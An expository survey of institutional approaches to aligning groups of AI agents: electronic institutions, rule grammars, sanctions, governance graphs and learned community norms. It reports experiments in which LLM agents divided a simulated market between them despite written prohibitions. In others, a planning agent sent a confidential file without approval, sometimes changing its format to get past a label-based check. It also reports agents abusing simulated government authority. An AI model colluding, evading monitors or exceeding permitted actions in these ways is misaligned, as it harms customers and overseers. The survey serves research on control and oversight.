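AMELI (2004) runs institutions written as formal rules. It gives every agent a governor, a program that all of the agent's messages must pass through and that blocks any message the protocol does not allow. The agents can come from anyone and use any method to decide what to say.

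Organisation models describe a group more by its division of work than by its conversations. In MOISE+ (2002), by Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier, the designer defines a structure of roles, groups and lines of authority, breaks the group's goals into missions, and then specifies which roles may or must take on which missions. A safety lead with authority over the whole system, the remedy that worked in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments with teams, would be easy to specify in this form.

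In OperA (2004), Virginia Dignum tried to leave agents more freedom. The designer sets each role's objectives and norms, and defines landmarks, which are states that an interaction must reach. Agents take on roles by agreeing to contracts and work out among themselves how to reach the landmarks.

| System | What the designer specifies | What the agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISLANDER and AMELI | Roles, protocols, routes between scenes, obligations | Which of the allowed messages to send |
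| MOISE+ | Roles, groups, authority, goals, and who may or must pursue them | How to carry out a mission, and whether to honour an obligation |
| OperA | Roles with objectives and norms; landmarks | The terms of their contracts and the way to each landmark |

For the pool game, an ISLANDER protocol could accept only the message "contribute 10". A MOISE+ model would oblige every agent in the role of member to take on the mission of funding the pool. An OperA model might set "the pool holds 40 units" as a landmark and let the members agree on how to reach it.

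*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* calls for a platform's rules to specify what agents may do, what information they can see, how their conflicts are adjudicated and what happens after a violation. Electronic institutions are good at specifying what agents may do and say. Adjudication is harder to reduce to a protocol, because a protocol can set who speaks when but can't determine which side is right.

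### A grammar for rules

These systems use different notations, which makes their rules hard to compare with one another or with human law. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), offer a common pattern that also works for rules in ordinary language. It has five components, and its usual name, ADICO, takes one letter from each, with the I coming from the middle of "aim":

- **Attributes:** whom the statement applies to.
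- **Deontic:** whether they must, may or must not act.
- **Aim:** the action or outcome in question.
- **Conditions:** when and where the statement applies.
- **Or else:** the penalty for a breach.

A shared strategy has only attributes, an aim and conditions. A norm adds the deontic, and a rule adds the "or else" as well. Here is the same conduct in the pool game in all three forms:

| Type | Statement for the pool game |
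|---|---|
| Strategy | Members of the pool contribute 10 units in every round. |
| Norm | Members of the pool **must** contribute 10 units in every round. |
| Rule | Members of the pool **must** contribute 10 units in every round, **or else** they lose 7 units. |

The strategy only describes what members do, so the others have no grounds to reproach a free-rider. The norm gives them those grounds. The rule adds a penalty larger than the 6 units an agent gains by withholding, so withholding leaves the agent worse off.

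Other rules must authorize someone to set the penalty and assign someone to impose it. A rule assigning the second job might read, "The registrar must deduct 7 units from any member that has not contributed when the round closes, or else it loses its post." That rule in turn requires someone to watch the registrar. Writing the rules out this way shows a designer where the chain of enforcement ends.

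*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that the "or else" is nearly all that separates a rule from a norm in this scheme, and that one can always assume some "or else" outside routine behaviour, since people who break a norm may lose friends or business. This is a strong point about motives. For software, though, it matters whether someone set the penalty in advance, because a program can apply a penalty of 7 units but not an unspecified amount of disapproval.

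The original grammar was also awkward for rules that create roles and statuses, so Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki's revision has a separate form for them. According to the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), such a statement needs at least the thing it constitutes, a constitutive function and a context. For example, "A transfer that reaches the pool before the round closes counts as a contribution." Without this statement, the rule in the table does not settle whether a late transfer spares a member the fine. Some recent proposals for AI agents reuse the grammar in governance graphs, which are public records of agents' standings and the events that change them.

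### Norms that serve a value

For a long time this research aimed mainly at coordination, and designers chose the goals. It took up value alignment directly when Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues proposed, in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, to align the institution as well as the agents. They define an online institution as a system that people and software agents can enter and leave, and in which every action passes through an interface that enforces the rules. They count Uber and Amazon as examples. The institution has no access to how participants make decisions, so its designers must allow for incompetent or malicious participants.

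Noriega and colleagues describe such a system in three parts: the relevant piece of the world, the institution as an abstract set of rules, and the technology that runs it. The three must match, so when a recognised action changes one, the other two must change accordingly. If a passenger has left the car but the app still shows a trip in progress, the institution has failed even if its rules are good.

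At any moment, the state of the institution is a finite set of observable facts, so the designers can treat alignment with a value as measurable. They break the value down into goals, give each goal a function that scores every possible state, and set an aspiration level, the lowest acceptable score. They then combine the goals' scores into a single score for the value. In the pool game, the value of cooperation might yield two goals: a total payoff of at least 60 and no principal below 15. If all four agents contribute, the total is 64 and each principal gets 16, so both goals are met. If one withholds, the total is 58 and three principals get 12, so neither goal is met. The designers can then improve the score by adding or removing actions, changing norms, or giving participants information that influences their choices.

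Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra automated part of this work in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). They simulated a society that taxes its members according to wealth, redistributes the money, and fines the evaders it catches. Its norms have adjustable parameters, such as the tax rates and the size of the fine. A search algorithm runs the simulation under many settings and keeps those that score best on a chosen value. For equality, the score depends on the Gini index, a standard measure of wealth inequality. Montes and Sierra also calculated how much each norm contributed to the result and whether one set of norms could serve two values at once.

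The method finds norms that a designer might not think of, but it optimizes only the given measure of the value. Suppose someone used it on the pool game and scored outcomes only by how equal the four payoffs are. Universal withholding, which gives everyone 10, would tie with universal contribution, which gives everyone 16. It would also beat an outcome that gives three principals 12 and one 22, even though that outcome is better for every principal. The search could therefore select a rule that forbids contributing. Adding total payoff as a second value would fix this case, but someone would have to decide how much equality to give up for a larger total.

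### Terms that need interpretation

The usual objection to this approach is that the rules people care about most contain words like "fair" and "harm", which have no exact definition. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958 that even plain words have this problem. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but people can disagree about roller skates or a toy car. A programmer who writes a list of banned vehicles settles these cases in advance, perhaps badly, and may overlook others.

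Noriega and colleagues accept that values depend on context and can conflict, so they leave the people involved, at least the owner, the builders and the users, to agree on what each value means in a particular institution. "Fair" is easier to define for a ticket office than for society at large. Each party also keeps its own way of scoring the institution, which can therefore meet the agreed goals and still be unacceptable to its users. But they assume that the parties can reach consensus on goals and measures, and a platform's owner usually has more say than its users. The method is useful because it makes the agreed interpretation visible and testable, but it cannot show that the agreement was fair.

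A designer can also specify an exact procedure for applying a word like "harmful" without defining the word. "An act counts as harmful if a majority of the review panel finds it so" is a formal rule, and software can check whether the panel voted. Courts work in a similar way. This seems to be the best reply to the part of the objection that concerns formal rules themselves, though the quality of the institution then depends on the panel.

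Language models could take over some of the panel's work because they can apply ordinary words to situations that nobody listed. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking three models whether each of 10 norms had been broken in 80 stories set in a household. The majority view of three human judges counted as the correct answer, and GPT-4 matched it more closely than two smaller models did. All three models are now old, so their error rates reveal little about current ones. A more lasting limitation is that a majority vote gives one right answer even to cases on which reasonable judges differ, and those are the cases that Hart's problem concerns.

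*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by He, Nadeem and colleagues, addresses disagreement over how to apply written principles. The researchers had a panel of language models apply such principles to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The models agreed more often after the researchers rewrote ambiguous principles, and also when they were given instructions for interpreting the text, similar to the canons of interpretation that judges follow. More agreement makes a rule more predictable, but models trained on similar data may also agree on a mistake.

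Models can also help write formal rules. Janatian and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn legislation into structured decision paths, and in a blind comparison, evaluators rated 60% of these as equal to or better than paths that people had written. This makes models useful for drafting, but the other 40% of the paths would have needed correction before software enforced them.

Using a model to judge other agents also adds a weakness that a fixed formula lacks, because agents can argue with the model or try to trick it. Designers can limit the damage by keeping exact rules for access, payments and the size of penalties, and using a model only to apply open-ended terms. They can also record the model's reasons and have a person hear appeals.

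## Institutions that change what agents gain and lose

Even a rule that software can check will fail if agents can gain by breaking it without being caught or punished. Supporters of changing incentives want to use fines, suspensions and rewards to ensure that agents gain most by complying. They argue that an agent's goals and the success of its training would then matter much less.

*Institutional AI*, a framework that Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues published in January 2026, makes this case at length. Developers can't be sure which goals a model has learned in training. The model may drop its principles when they get in the way of a task, or follow them only while it thinks someone is testing it. Agents that pass their tests individually may still collude. A published schedule of fines applies equally to all agents, whichever developer made them, and an auditor can check it without access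 to any model. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, training gives agents norms, and the institution adds the "or else", a penalty for breaking them.

### How large the sanction must be

The framework starts from a simple change to each agent's payoff:

new payoff of *i* = old payoff of *i* − sanction on *i*

Withholding gains 6 in the pool game, so a fine of more than 6 deters it if the institution detects every breach. If it detects only half of them, an agent that withholds pays the fine half the time, and the fine must exceed 12. In general, an agent that cares only about its average payoff will comply if

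chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach.

Pierucci and colleagues prove, as a general result, that a large enough sanction makes the outcome with the highest total payoff a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from it alone. The sanction is large enough if it exceeds the most that any agent could otherwise gain by doing so.

They also claim that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do. The proof does not establish this, because it only considers the case where all other agents comply. This restriction makes no difference in the pool game, where withholding gains 6 however many others contribute. It does matter in the following two-player game, described by one player's payoffs with and without a fine of 2 for defecting.

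| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −4 |
| **Defect, no fine** | 4 | 1 |
| **Defect, fine of 2** | 2 | −1 |

Without the fine, a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator. The fine of 2 exceeds this gain, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, as the proof shows. But a player who expects the other to defect still does better by defecting (−1) than by cooperating (−4), so mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and the fine lowers each player's payoff there from 1 to −1. If *q* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 7*q* − 4 and defecting is worth 3*q* − 1, so a player should cooperate only if *q* is above 3/4. To make cooperation dominant, the fine would have to exceed 5.

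A smaller fine can work if someone also promises to compensate cooperators whose partner defects. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who can promise rewards but can't fine anyone or change the rules of a game. They prove that in any finite game where each player has at least two options, the outsider can make any equilibrium dominant by promising rewards that never have to be paid. Here, with the fine of 2 in place, the outsider could promise 4 units to anyone who cooperates while the other defects. A lone cooperator would then get 0, which is better than the −1 from defecting too. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and the outsider pays nothing. Without the fine, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, and the outsider would have to pay each player 1 to secure it.

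Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can observe what each player did and that the players trust it to pay. The promised payment must also be small enough that two players can't profit by triggering it and splitting the money.

Even a dominant strategy does not bind an agent "whatever it wants", because the formula subtracts the sanction from the agent's own payoff. A fine of 7 units deters an agent that wants units. An agent with another goal may accept the fine to pursue that goal, or may not care about the fine at all. Suspension is more reliable, since an agent that can't act can hardly pursue any goal, but it works partly by blocking actions, as regimentation does.

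### The governance graph

Under Pierucci and colleagues' proposal, the institution sits outside the agents and has three parts:

- The **graph** links an agent's possible standings by permitted moves, each with a trigger, a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again.
- The **manifest** is a public, machine-readable statement of the rules.
- The **governance engine** applies the rules. One component, the Oracle, checks public records for breaches. Another, the Controller, changes the offender's standing and imposes the penalty.

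The smallest graph has two standings, active and suspended, so it treats a first slip like a long-running cartel. A graph with four can respond in proportion. Suppose that the four agents play the pool game repeatedly, the Oracle detects every breach, and the fine is 7. The other three agents always contribute, and agent 2 moves through the graph as follows:

1. **Active.** Agent 2 withholds in round 1 and gets 22. The Oracle finds no contribution from it in the record, and the Controller moves it to Warning.
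2. **Warning.** The Oracle watches agent 2 more closely, but agent 2 has lost nothing so far. It withholds again in round 2. The Controller moves it to Fined and takes 7 of its 22 units.
3. **Fined.** Agent 2 withholds a third time, and the Controller moves it to Suspended.
4. **Suspended.** Agent 2 can't use the pool. It keeps its own 10 units each round, 6 fewer than it would get as a contributor, until a formal procedure restores it to Active.

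Agent 2 could have returned to Active earlier, either through a voluntary compliance programme while in Warning or by earning credits for good conduct while in Fined. These routes give an offender a reason to reform. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists failed repair and cascading punishment among the risks in groups of agents that share resources.

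The example also shows a weakness in giving a warning before a fine. After two rounds agent 2 has 22 + 15 = 37 units, while an agent that contributed in both has 32. A fine of 7 is enough to deter the second breach on its own, but the first breach drew only a warning. If warnings lapse, an agent could offend once, wait for a clean record and offend again without being fined. Pierucci and colleagues list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that later research should test for. Keeping warnings on record for longer would help, though it would also make the institution less forgiving.

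Pierucci and colleagues also argue for graphs because checking a graph takes less work than checking every pair of agents. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent is harmless alone. A designer can instead check once that the graph makes breaches unprofitable, and then only has to monitor each agent's standing. They conclude that checking the graph gets no harder as more agents join.

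That holds only if the gain from a breach stays the same as the group grows, and in the pool game it rises. With eight members, each unit in the pool returns 0.2 to its contributor instead of 0.4, so withholding gains 8 and the fine of 7 no longer deters it. A designer who noticed this could set the fine above 10, which would deter withholding in a group of any size. So checking the graph once may be enough, but the designer first has to find the largest possible gain, including what several agents could gain by acting together.

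### Collusion in a simulated market

A companion paper led by Bracale Syrnikov, also titled *Institutional AI*, tested a governance graph on AI agents that ran two competing firms. The firms competed in a Cournot market with two products. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment was designed to replicate earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which language models divided such a market between them without being told to.

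Lin and colleagues' figures show why firms might do this. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. One firm can make a unit of product A for 40 and a unit of product B for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices settle at about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, 60 units of it, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

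Competition is already a Nash equilibrium of a single round here, so the framework's proof would require no sanction at all. Firms can still sustain collusion over many rounds, because each expects the other to retaliate if it breaks ranks. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore use a different condition:

chance that evidence leads to a sanction × expected loss from the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion

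The extra profit in the example is about 356 a round. The institution's fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. On a profit of 1,800, the 35% fine is 630, which offsets the extra profit on average if at least 56% of collusive rounds lead to a fine. The 100% fine offsets it if about 20% do. If the Oracle needs several rounds to build a case, though, the sanction has to outweigh the extra profit from all of them.

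The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all fairly light models from 2025. Three pairings put a model against itself and three put different models against each other. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit, saw past prices and quantities, and kept notes from round to round. There were three conditions:

- no governance;
- a written notice in the prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices;
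- a governance graph with the four standings above and a short-lived one for rehabilitated firms, plus a notice each round about both firms' standings and how to recover.

The measure of collusion combined two signs of market division. One was specialisation, meaning how unevenly a firm spread its output over the two products. The other was concentration, meaning how far one firm dominated each product. The researchers compared both with the competitive level and gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). These are the results for 90 runs per condition:

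| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had mixed effects. It lowered the mean from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but the mean for GPT-5 Mini was higher with the prohibition (3.60) than without it (2.93).

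Agents often broke the rules despite the fine schedule. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028.20 and was still in the penalised state in round 25. The agents seem to have learned partly from being punished, whereas the inequality describes agents that work out the penalty in advance.

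The experiment is good evidence that the whole package reduced market division, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Agents under the graph also received a notice every round with instructions to diversify across products, while the written prohibition was less specific about what to do and never changed. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

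Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that agents under pressure to optimise do not reliably obey written prohibitions. Experiments by Abdullah X suggest that this depends on the rule and the task. In these experiments, a planning agent had a confidential file that it could send to an outside specialist only with approval or, in some cases, after authorised removal of sensitive content. With no rule in its prompt, the agent broke this restriction in 46 of 384 episodes. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed rule, which explained that converting the file to another form did not lift the restriction, reduced it to none.

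Several differences could explain why a written rule worked better there. Sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise as forbidden, while market division is a pattern that develops over many rounds. The agent also gave up little by complying, since approval was available and gave it a payoff of 9 instead of 10. The studies also used different models. They suggest that a clear written rule may be enough when the breach is obvious and the agent loses little by complying, and that sanctions are more useful when the breach is less obvious or the agent loses more.

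### Incentives inside one AI system

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies the same idea to the parts of a single AI system. Chai compares training by human feedback to a city without property rights, where police have to judge every dealing between residents. In a city with clear property rights and enforceable contracts, most people have reason to behave well even when no police are present. Chai wants the internal organisation of an AI system to give its parts similar reasons to behave well without constant supervision.

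The proposal borrows from three economists. Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, and Chai infers that a system should have a few competing modules, since competition between thousands of tiny parts would use too much computation. Armen Alchian treated property as a right to the benefits of a resource, and the equivalent for a module is the computing power it earns by performing well. Steven Cheung saw customs and courtesies as transactions too, so Chai counts fixed links between modules as part of the system's internal market.

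Chai's design has five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Suppose a user asks a question and the system could invent a plausible answer with little computation. The knowledge module finds that the invented answer contradicts its stored facts and penalizes the adaptation module, which took the shortcut. The rules module penalizes the exploration module, which produced the false content. The two penalized modules have less computing power next time, while the reasoning module, which could have found a true answer, competes for more. Over many rounds, the modules come to lose more by inventing answers than by working them out.

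People still decide which modules exist, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch how the balance shifts. For example, they would need to intervene if the rules module's share of resources fell almost to zero. Chai regards this oversight as permanent and expects ordinary training to continue alongside it.

No experiment supports the proposal, and its example assumes much of what it needs to show. An invented answer incurs a penalty only if the knowledge module holds a fact that contradicts it, but systems are most likely to invent answers when they know little. The designer must also be able to tell the modules' contributions apart, which is difficult in a language model that uses the same parameters for many functions. Chai concedes that all five modules might settle on bland answers that use few resources and provoke no conflict. Like mutual defection in the game above,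 this outcome would be a stable equilibrium, but the system would be useless.

### Violations that nobody sees

Economists often propose larger penalties when detection is weak, but an agent can't lose more than it has. If one breach in ten is detected in the pool game, the fine has to exceed 60 to deter withholding, but an agent that withholds while the others contribute has only 22. A fine that takes everything from that round deters withholding only if the chance of detection is above 6/22, or about 27%.

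Suspension can reach further because it takes future income. Each round outside the pool costs an agent 6. If *p* is the chance of detection, a suspension of *k* rounds deters a single breach when

*p* × 6*k* > 6, or *k* > 1/*p*.

If one breach in ten is detected, a suspension of 11 rounds is enough to deter breaches. This holds only if the agent expects to stay in the pool that long, cares about later rounds as much as the present one, and cannot return under a new name.

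The alternative is to improve detection. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* considers methods that competition authorities use on people, including audits and leniency for whistleblowers. If the first colluder to report escapes its fine, colluders have reason to distrust each other. Leniency is less useful when agents fall into a collusive pattern without agreeing to it, because there may be no plot to report. The paper describes attributing blame as an open problem for AI agents.

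Detection also depends on which records the institution uses. In one condition of Abdullah X's experiments, an automatic check relied on the file's current permission label, which an ordinary change of format could alter. Prohibited transfers got through in 22 of the 96 episodes designed to test this weakness. A check that used the original permission, along with any approval granted since, let none through. It blocked prohibited attempts in 51 of all 384 episodes, and in 44 of those the agent went on to finish the task properly.

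### Rules that miss the harm

An institution can detect every breach of its rules and still fail to protect anyone if the rules measure the wrong thing. The market experiment's tiers track specialisation and concentration, but high prices are what harm customers. Suppose the two firms made 30 units of each product. Prices would be 70, the same as under full market division, and both firms would earn more than under competition. Yet the tier would be 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates. The Oracle might still have opened a case, since it also watched for firms whose quantities stayed close together, but the study's main measure would have recorded a success.

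Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without ending the harm. One remedy is to compare prices directly with the competitive level, which is easy in a simulation because the researchers know every firm's costs. A real regulator would have to estimate those costs, and could fine honest firms if it got them wrong.

Rules for individual agents can also miss harms that only a group produces. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated finance, gives a formal counterexample in which every agent passes its own checks but the group does not comply. Its simulations use simple decision rules instead of language models, so they illustrate how this can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does. An institution can address this by adding rules about group outcomes, but it then has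 to decide how to divide the penalty among agents that each followed their own rules.

These errors would matter more if developers trained new models on the behaviour of agents in a well-designed institution, as Pierucci and colleagues also suggest. They hope the models would learn cooperative habits that no human rater could fully describe. But if the institution's rules missed a harm, the new models could also learn to cause it, and would then keep causing it in places where the institution has no authority.

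### Who enforces on the enforcers

Whoever imposes the sanctions can also abuse them. In the pool game, an agent facing a fine of 7 would pay the registrar up to 7 to overlook the breach. If the designer raises the fine to 13 because only half of all breaches are detected, a caught offender would pay up to 13. Raising fines to make up for weak detection therefore also raises the bribes that offenders would pay. Suppose an auditor discovers one bribe in four, and the registrar then loses its post. The post must be worth more than 52 to the registrar to outweigh a bribe of 13, and somebody still has to check the auditor.

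At least in simulations, AI agents sometimes abuse positions of authority. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models play government bodies, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three invented constitutions. A separate model judged the transcripts for corruption and other abuses. Under the constitution that spread authority and oversight most widely, 30% of runs with GPT-5 Mini had at least one clear failure, compared with 87.5% and 75% under the other two. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 10%, compared with 40% and 80%.

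S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. Their results support the claim that structure matters, but are less convincing on whether it matters more than the model. Even under the constitution with the most distributed authority, failure rates ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for three small Qwen models. Most of the rates are multiples of 10%, so each is probably based on about ten runs. The constitutions also differed in several ways at once.

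Pierucci and colleagues would give the enforcer as little discretion as possible. In the market experiment, the Oracle was a fixed program with no language model in it. The Controller could make only the moves declared in the manifest, and it recorded each one in a log it could add to but not delete from. An outsider could therefore compare the log with the manifest and find any penalty that the rules did not allow. This guards well against bribery and favouritism in routine cases, but it works less well for rules that need interpretation.

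It doesn't restrain the people who write the manifest. They choose the thresholds and the fines, and the log will look regular even if a rule is biased. Pierucci and colleagues leave the process for changing graphs to future research. The long-lasting commons Ostrom studied offer one model, since their monitors answered to the users and most users could take part in changing the rules. In the pool game, the four principals could hold the power to replace the registrar and revise the fine, and each would lose 6 units a round if cooperation collapsed. They might have to pay someone to read the log, though, as Törbel paid its official half of each fine.

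## Agents that learn a community's norms

A schedule of fines covers only written rules. A purchasing agent that joins a trade association or an online forum will also encounter unwritten rules, some of which will change while it is there. Supporters of learned norms therefore want agents to have normative competence, the ability to discover and follow such rules themselves. The alignment target is then whatever the community currently treats as acceptable, which the developer does not have to list in advance.

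Two accounts have shaped this position. In *Alignment is social* (2025), a talk to AI safety researchers, Gillian Hadfield draws on her training in economics and decades of teaching law. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, starts from how people judge what is appropriate in a given situation.

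### From a theory of law to normative competence

Hadfield's argument builds on *What Is Law?* (2012), which she wrote with the political scientist Barry Weingast. They asked how a community without police could punish wrongdoing. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers and may cheat either of them, and the buyers can punish him only by no longer buying from him. Suppose, for illustration, that the seller gains 5 by cheating one buyer and loses 3 for each buyer who leaves. If only the cheated buyer leaves, the seller still comes out 2 ahead. If both leave, he ends up 1 behind. The threat of losing customers therefore deters him only if he expects the buyer he did not cheat to leave too.

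That buyer has two reasons to hesitate. She may not think a late delivery, say, counts as cheating, since each buyer has her own view of what is wrongful. Even if she does, a boycott only loses her a good supplier unless the other buyer joins in. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a public classification of acts into wrongful and not wrongful. It can come from an elder, a court or a written code, and whoever issues it needs no power to punish. It works because each buyer knows the other will consult it too.

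The buyers will support the classification only if it protects each of them often enough to make up for what they lose by joining boycotts. They also have to be able to predict it, and Hadfield and Weingast use this requirement to explain why legal systems tend to value public, clear, stable and general rules. As in Lewis's account of conventions, each buyer does what they expect the others to do, but here they coordinate on whom to punish.

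Hadfield extends this into an argument about AI, which runs as follows:

1. People gain by dividing up work, but someone who gathers berries while another fetches water needs to be confident of getting some water.
2. Rules provide that confidence if third parties punish people who break them.
3. Third parties have to agree on what counts as a breach. A small band can settle this by talking around a fire. Larger and more varied groups have more disputes, so they come to need elders, courts and legislatures.
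4. Norms are therefore the changing result of what people do, punish and argue about. A set of preference ratings or a list of principles records them at one moment.
5. An agent that joins a community has to keep track of this system, and the best evidence is what people punish and which authorities they consult before they punish.

Hadfield gives the example of a worker paid a dollar for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she can foresee that her employer might deduct the damage from her pay and that people would think her a fool. A robot trained only on the payment for boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield thinks the community's norms complete the contract, and that an agent needs the same ability to consult them.

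An audience member asked whether RLHF could extract a person's knowledge of the norms. Hadfield agreed that people have this knowledge, but said it goes out of date when the norms change, as rules about wearing masks did during the COVID pandemic. She also criticizes Constitutional AI, because a phrase like "due process" has little settled meaning until an institution decides what it requires.

That criticism is weaker against newer constitutions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's latest constitution contrasts rigid rules with judgment that can adapt to new situations, and that a model trained for judgment should in principle cope better with change. But judgment is not enough without local knowledge. A sensible model could work out that it should not break a vase, but not that the members of a particular forum ignore anyone who posts without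 a greeting.

*Alignment is social*, the ICML abstract of an earlier version of the talk, proposes normative competence along with training models to justify their actions in ways that stand up in debate and having juries of people oversee what models do.

### Appropriateness and the polychrome quilt

Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared across much of society, encourages it. On this account, people queue because frowning at queue-jumpers is itself a widespread convention. Norms can be explicit, such as laws and proverbs, or implicit, such as how close to stand to a stranger. People can recognise a breach of an implicit norm without being able to state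 the rule. Friends and families also develop their own standards, such as taking turns to pay for dinner.

The theory models a person much like a language model. Given a situation and a memory, the brain continues the pattern, and the model needs no reward signal to explain why. This leads to an exact test of whether an actor is sensitive to a convention. Let *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) be the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *o* with memory *m*. Now edit the memory, replacing every record of someone doing *a* in that situation with a different action *b*, and call the result *m*′. The actor is sensitive to the convention if

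*p*(*a* | *o*, *m*′) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*) and *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*′) < *p*(*b* | *o*, *m*′).

In other words, *a* becomes less likely than before and less likely than *b*. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone whose memories of people saying "hello" all change to "duck duck duck". If she is sensitive to the convention, she will start greeting people with "duck duck duck". A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by editing the conversations in its context.

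*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, takes the argument further. It rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would agree on a single set of values. The researchers find this assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. They prefer an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. The patches stay different, and conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch them together.

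They argue that deep disagreements have outlasted improvements in education and information, and that trying to implement one vision of human values can become coercive, because it treats everyone who disagrees as mistaken. The first argument is weaker than the second. Nobody has observed people reasoning under ideal conditions, so disagreement under ordinary conditions cannot refute the claim that people would agree under ideal ones. But even someone who expects people to agree eventually has to decide how AI should behave until they do, and the risk of coercion remains during that time.

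Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for AI that has to work among lasting disagreements:

- **Contextual grounding:** systems need information about where they are and whom they are dealing with.
- **Community customization:** communities can shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** systems keep learning from approval and disapproval after their release.
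- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over part of a system's behaviour.

They compare an assistant for comedy writers with one for technical support. A mildly offensive joke may suit the first but would be unacceptable from the second. A single system for both has to suit the less forgiving audience, which they think explains why chatbots often sound like a corporate helpdesk. They acknowledge a drawback of the first principle, which is that information about a user's surroundings is often private.

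### Where the two accounts differ

Hadfield, like Leibo and colleagues, treats sanctions as the key to what a norm is and holds that even standards of good argument vary between communities. Hadfield has also worked with Leibo on experiments. But they would have an agent look for different things. Hadfield wants it to identify the authorities that people consult and predict how those authorities will classify an act. Leibo and colleagues think that many norms have no such authority behind them, and that some can't be put into words for a court to announce.

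The two models also explain compliance differently. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers weigh the cost of a boycott against its benefits, while actors in the theory of appropriateness continue familiar patterns. Leibo and colleagues do not deny that incentives affect people, but they consider their own model simpler.

Hadfield and the quilt essay differ on what to build. Hadfield compares a competent agent to a person who could be dropped into any community on Earth and work out how to behave. The quilt essay favours many specialised systems, each adapted by the people who use it. For a forum whose members dislike anything that sounds like advertising, Hadfield's approach would use a general agent that notices whose posts the members ignore. Leibo's team would rather let the members correct an assistant of their own.

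Hadfield's argument is also compatible with rational convergence. Even if two buyers would agree after long reflection, they need a shared answer now about whether to boycott a seller.

### What silly rules reveal

An agent that tries to learn norms by working out their purpose will miss many of them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from ethnographic work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, and avoid bright feathers. When one man made extra-long arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him and saw the arrows as a sign that he was no longer properly Awá. An AI system that learned only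 what makes an arrow fly would leave out most of these practices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. They stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. Their model, based on Hadfield and Weingast's theory, shows how silly rules could be useful to the group.

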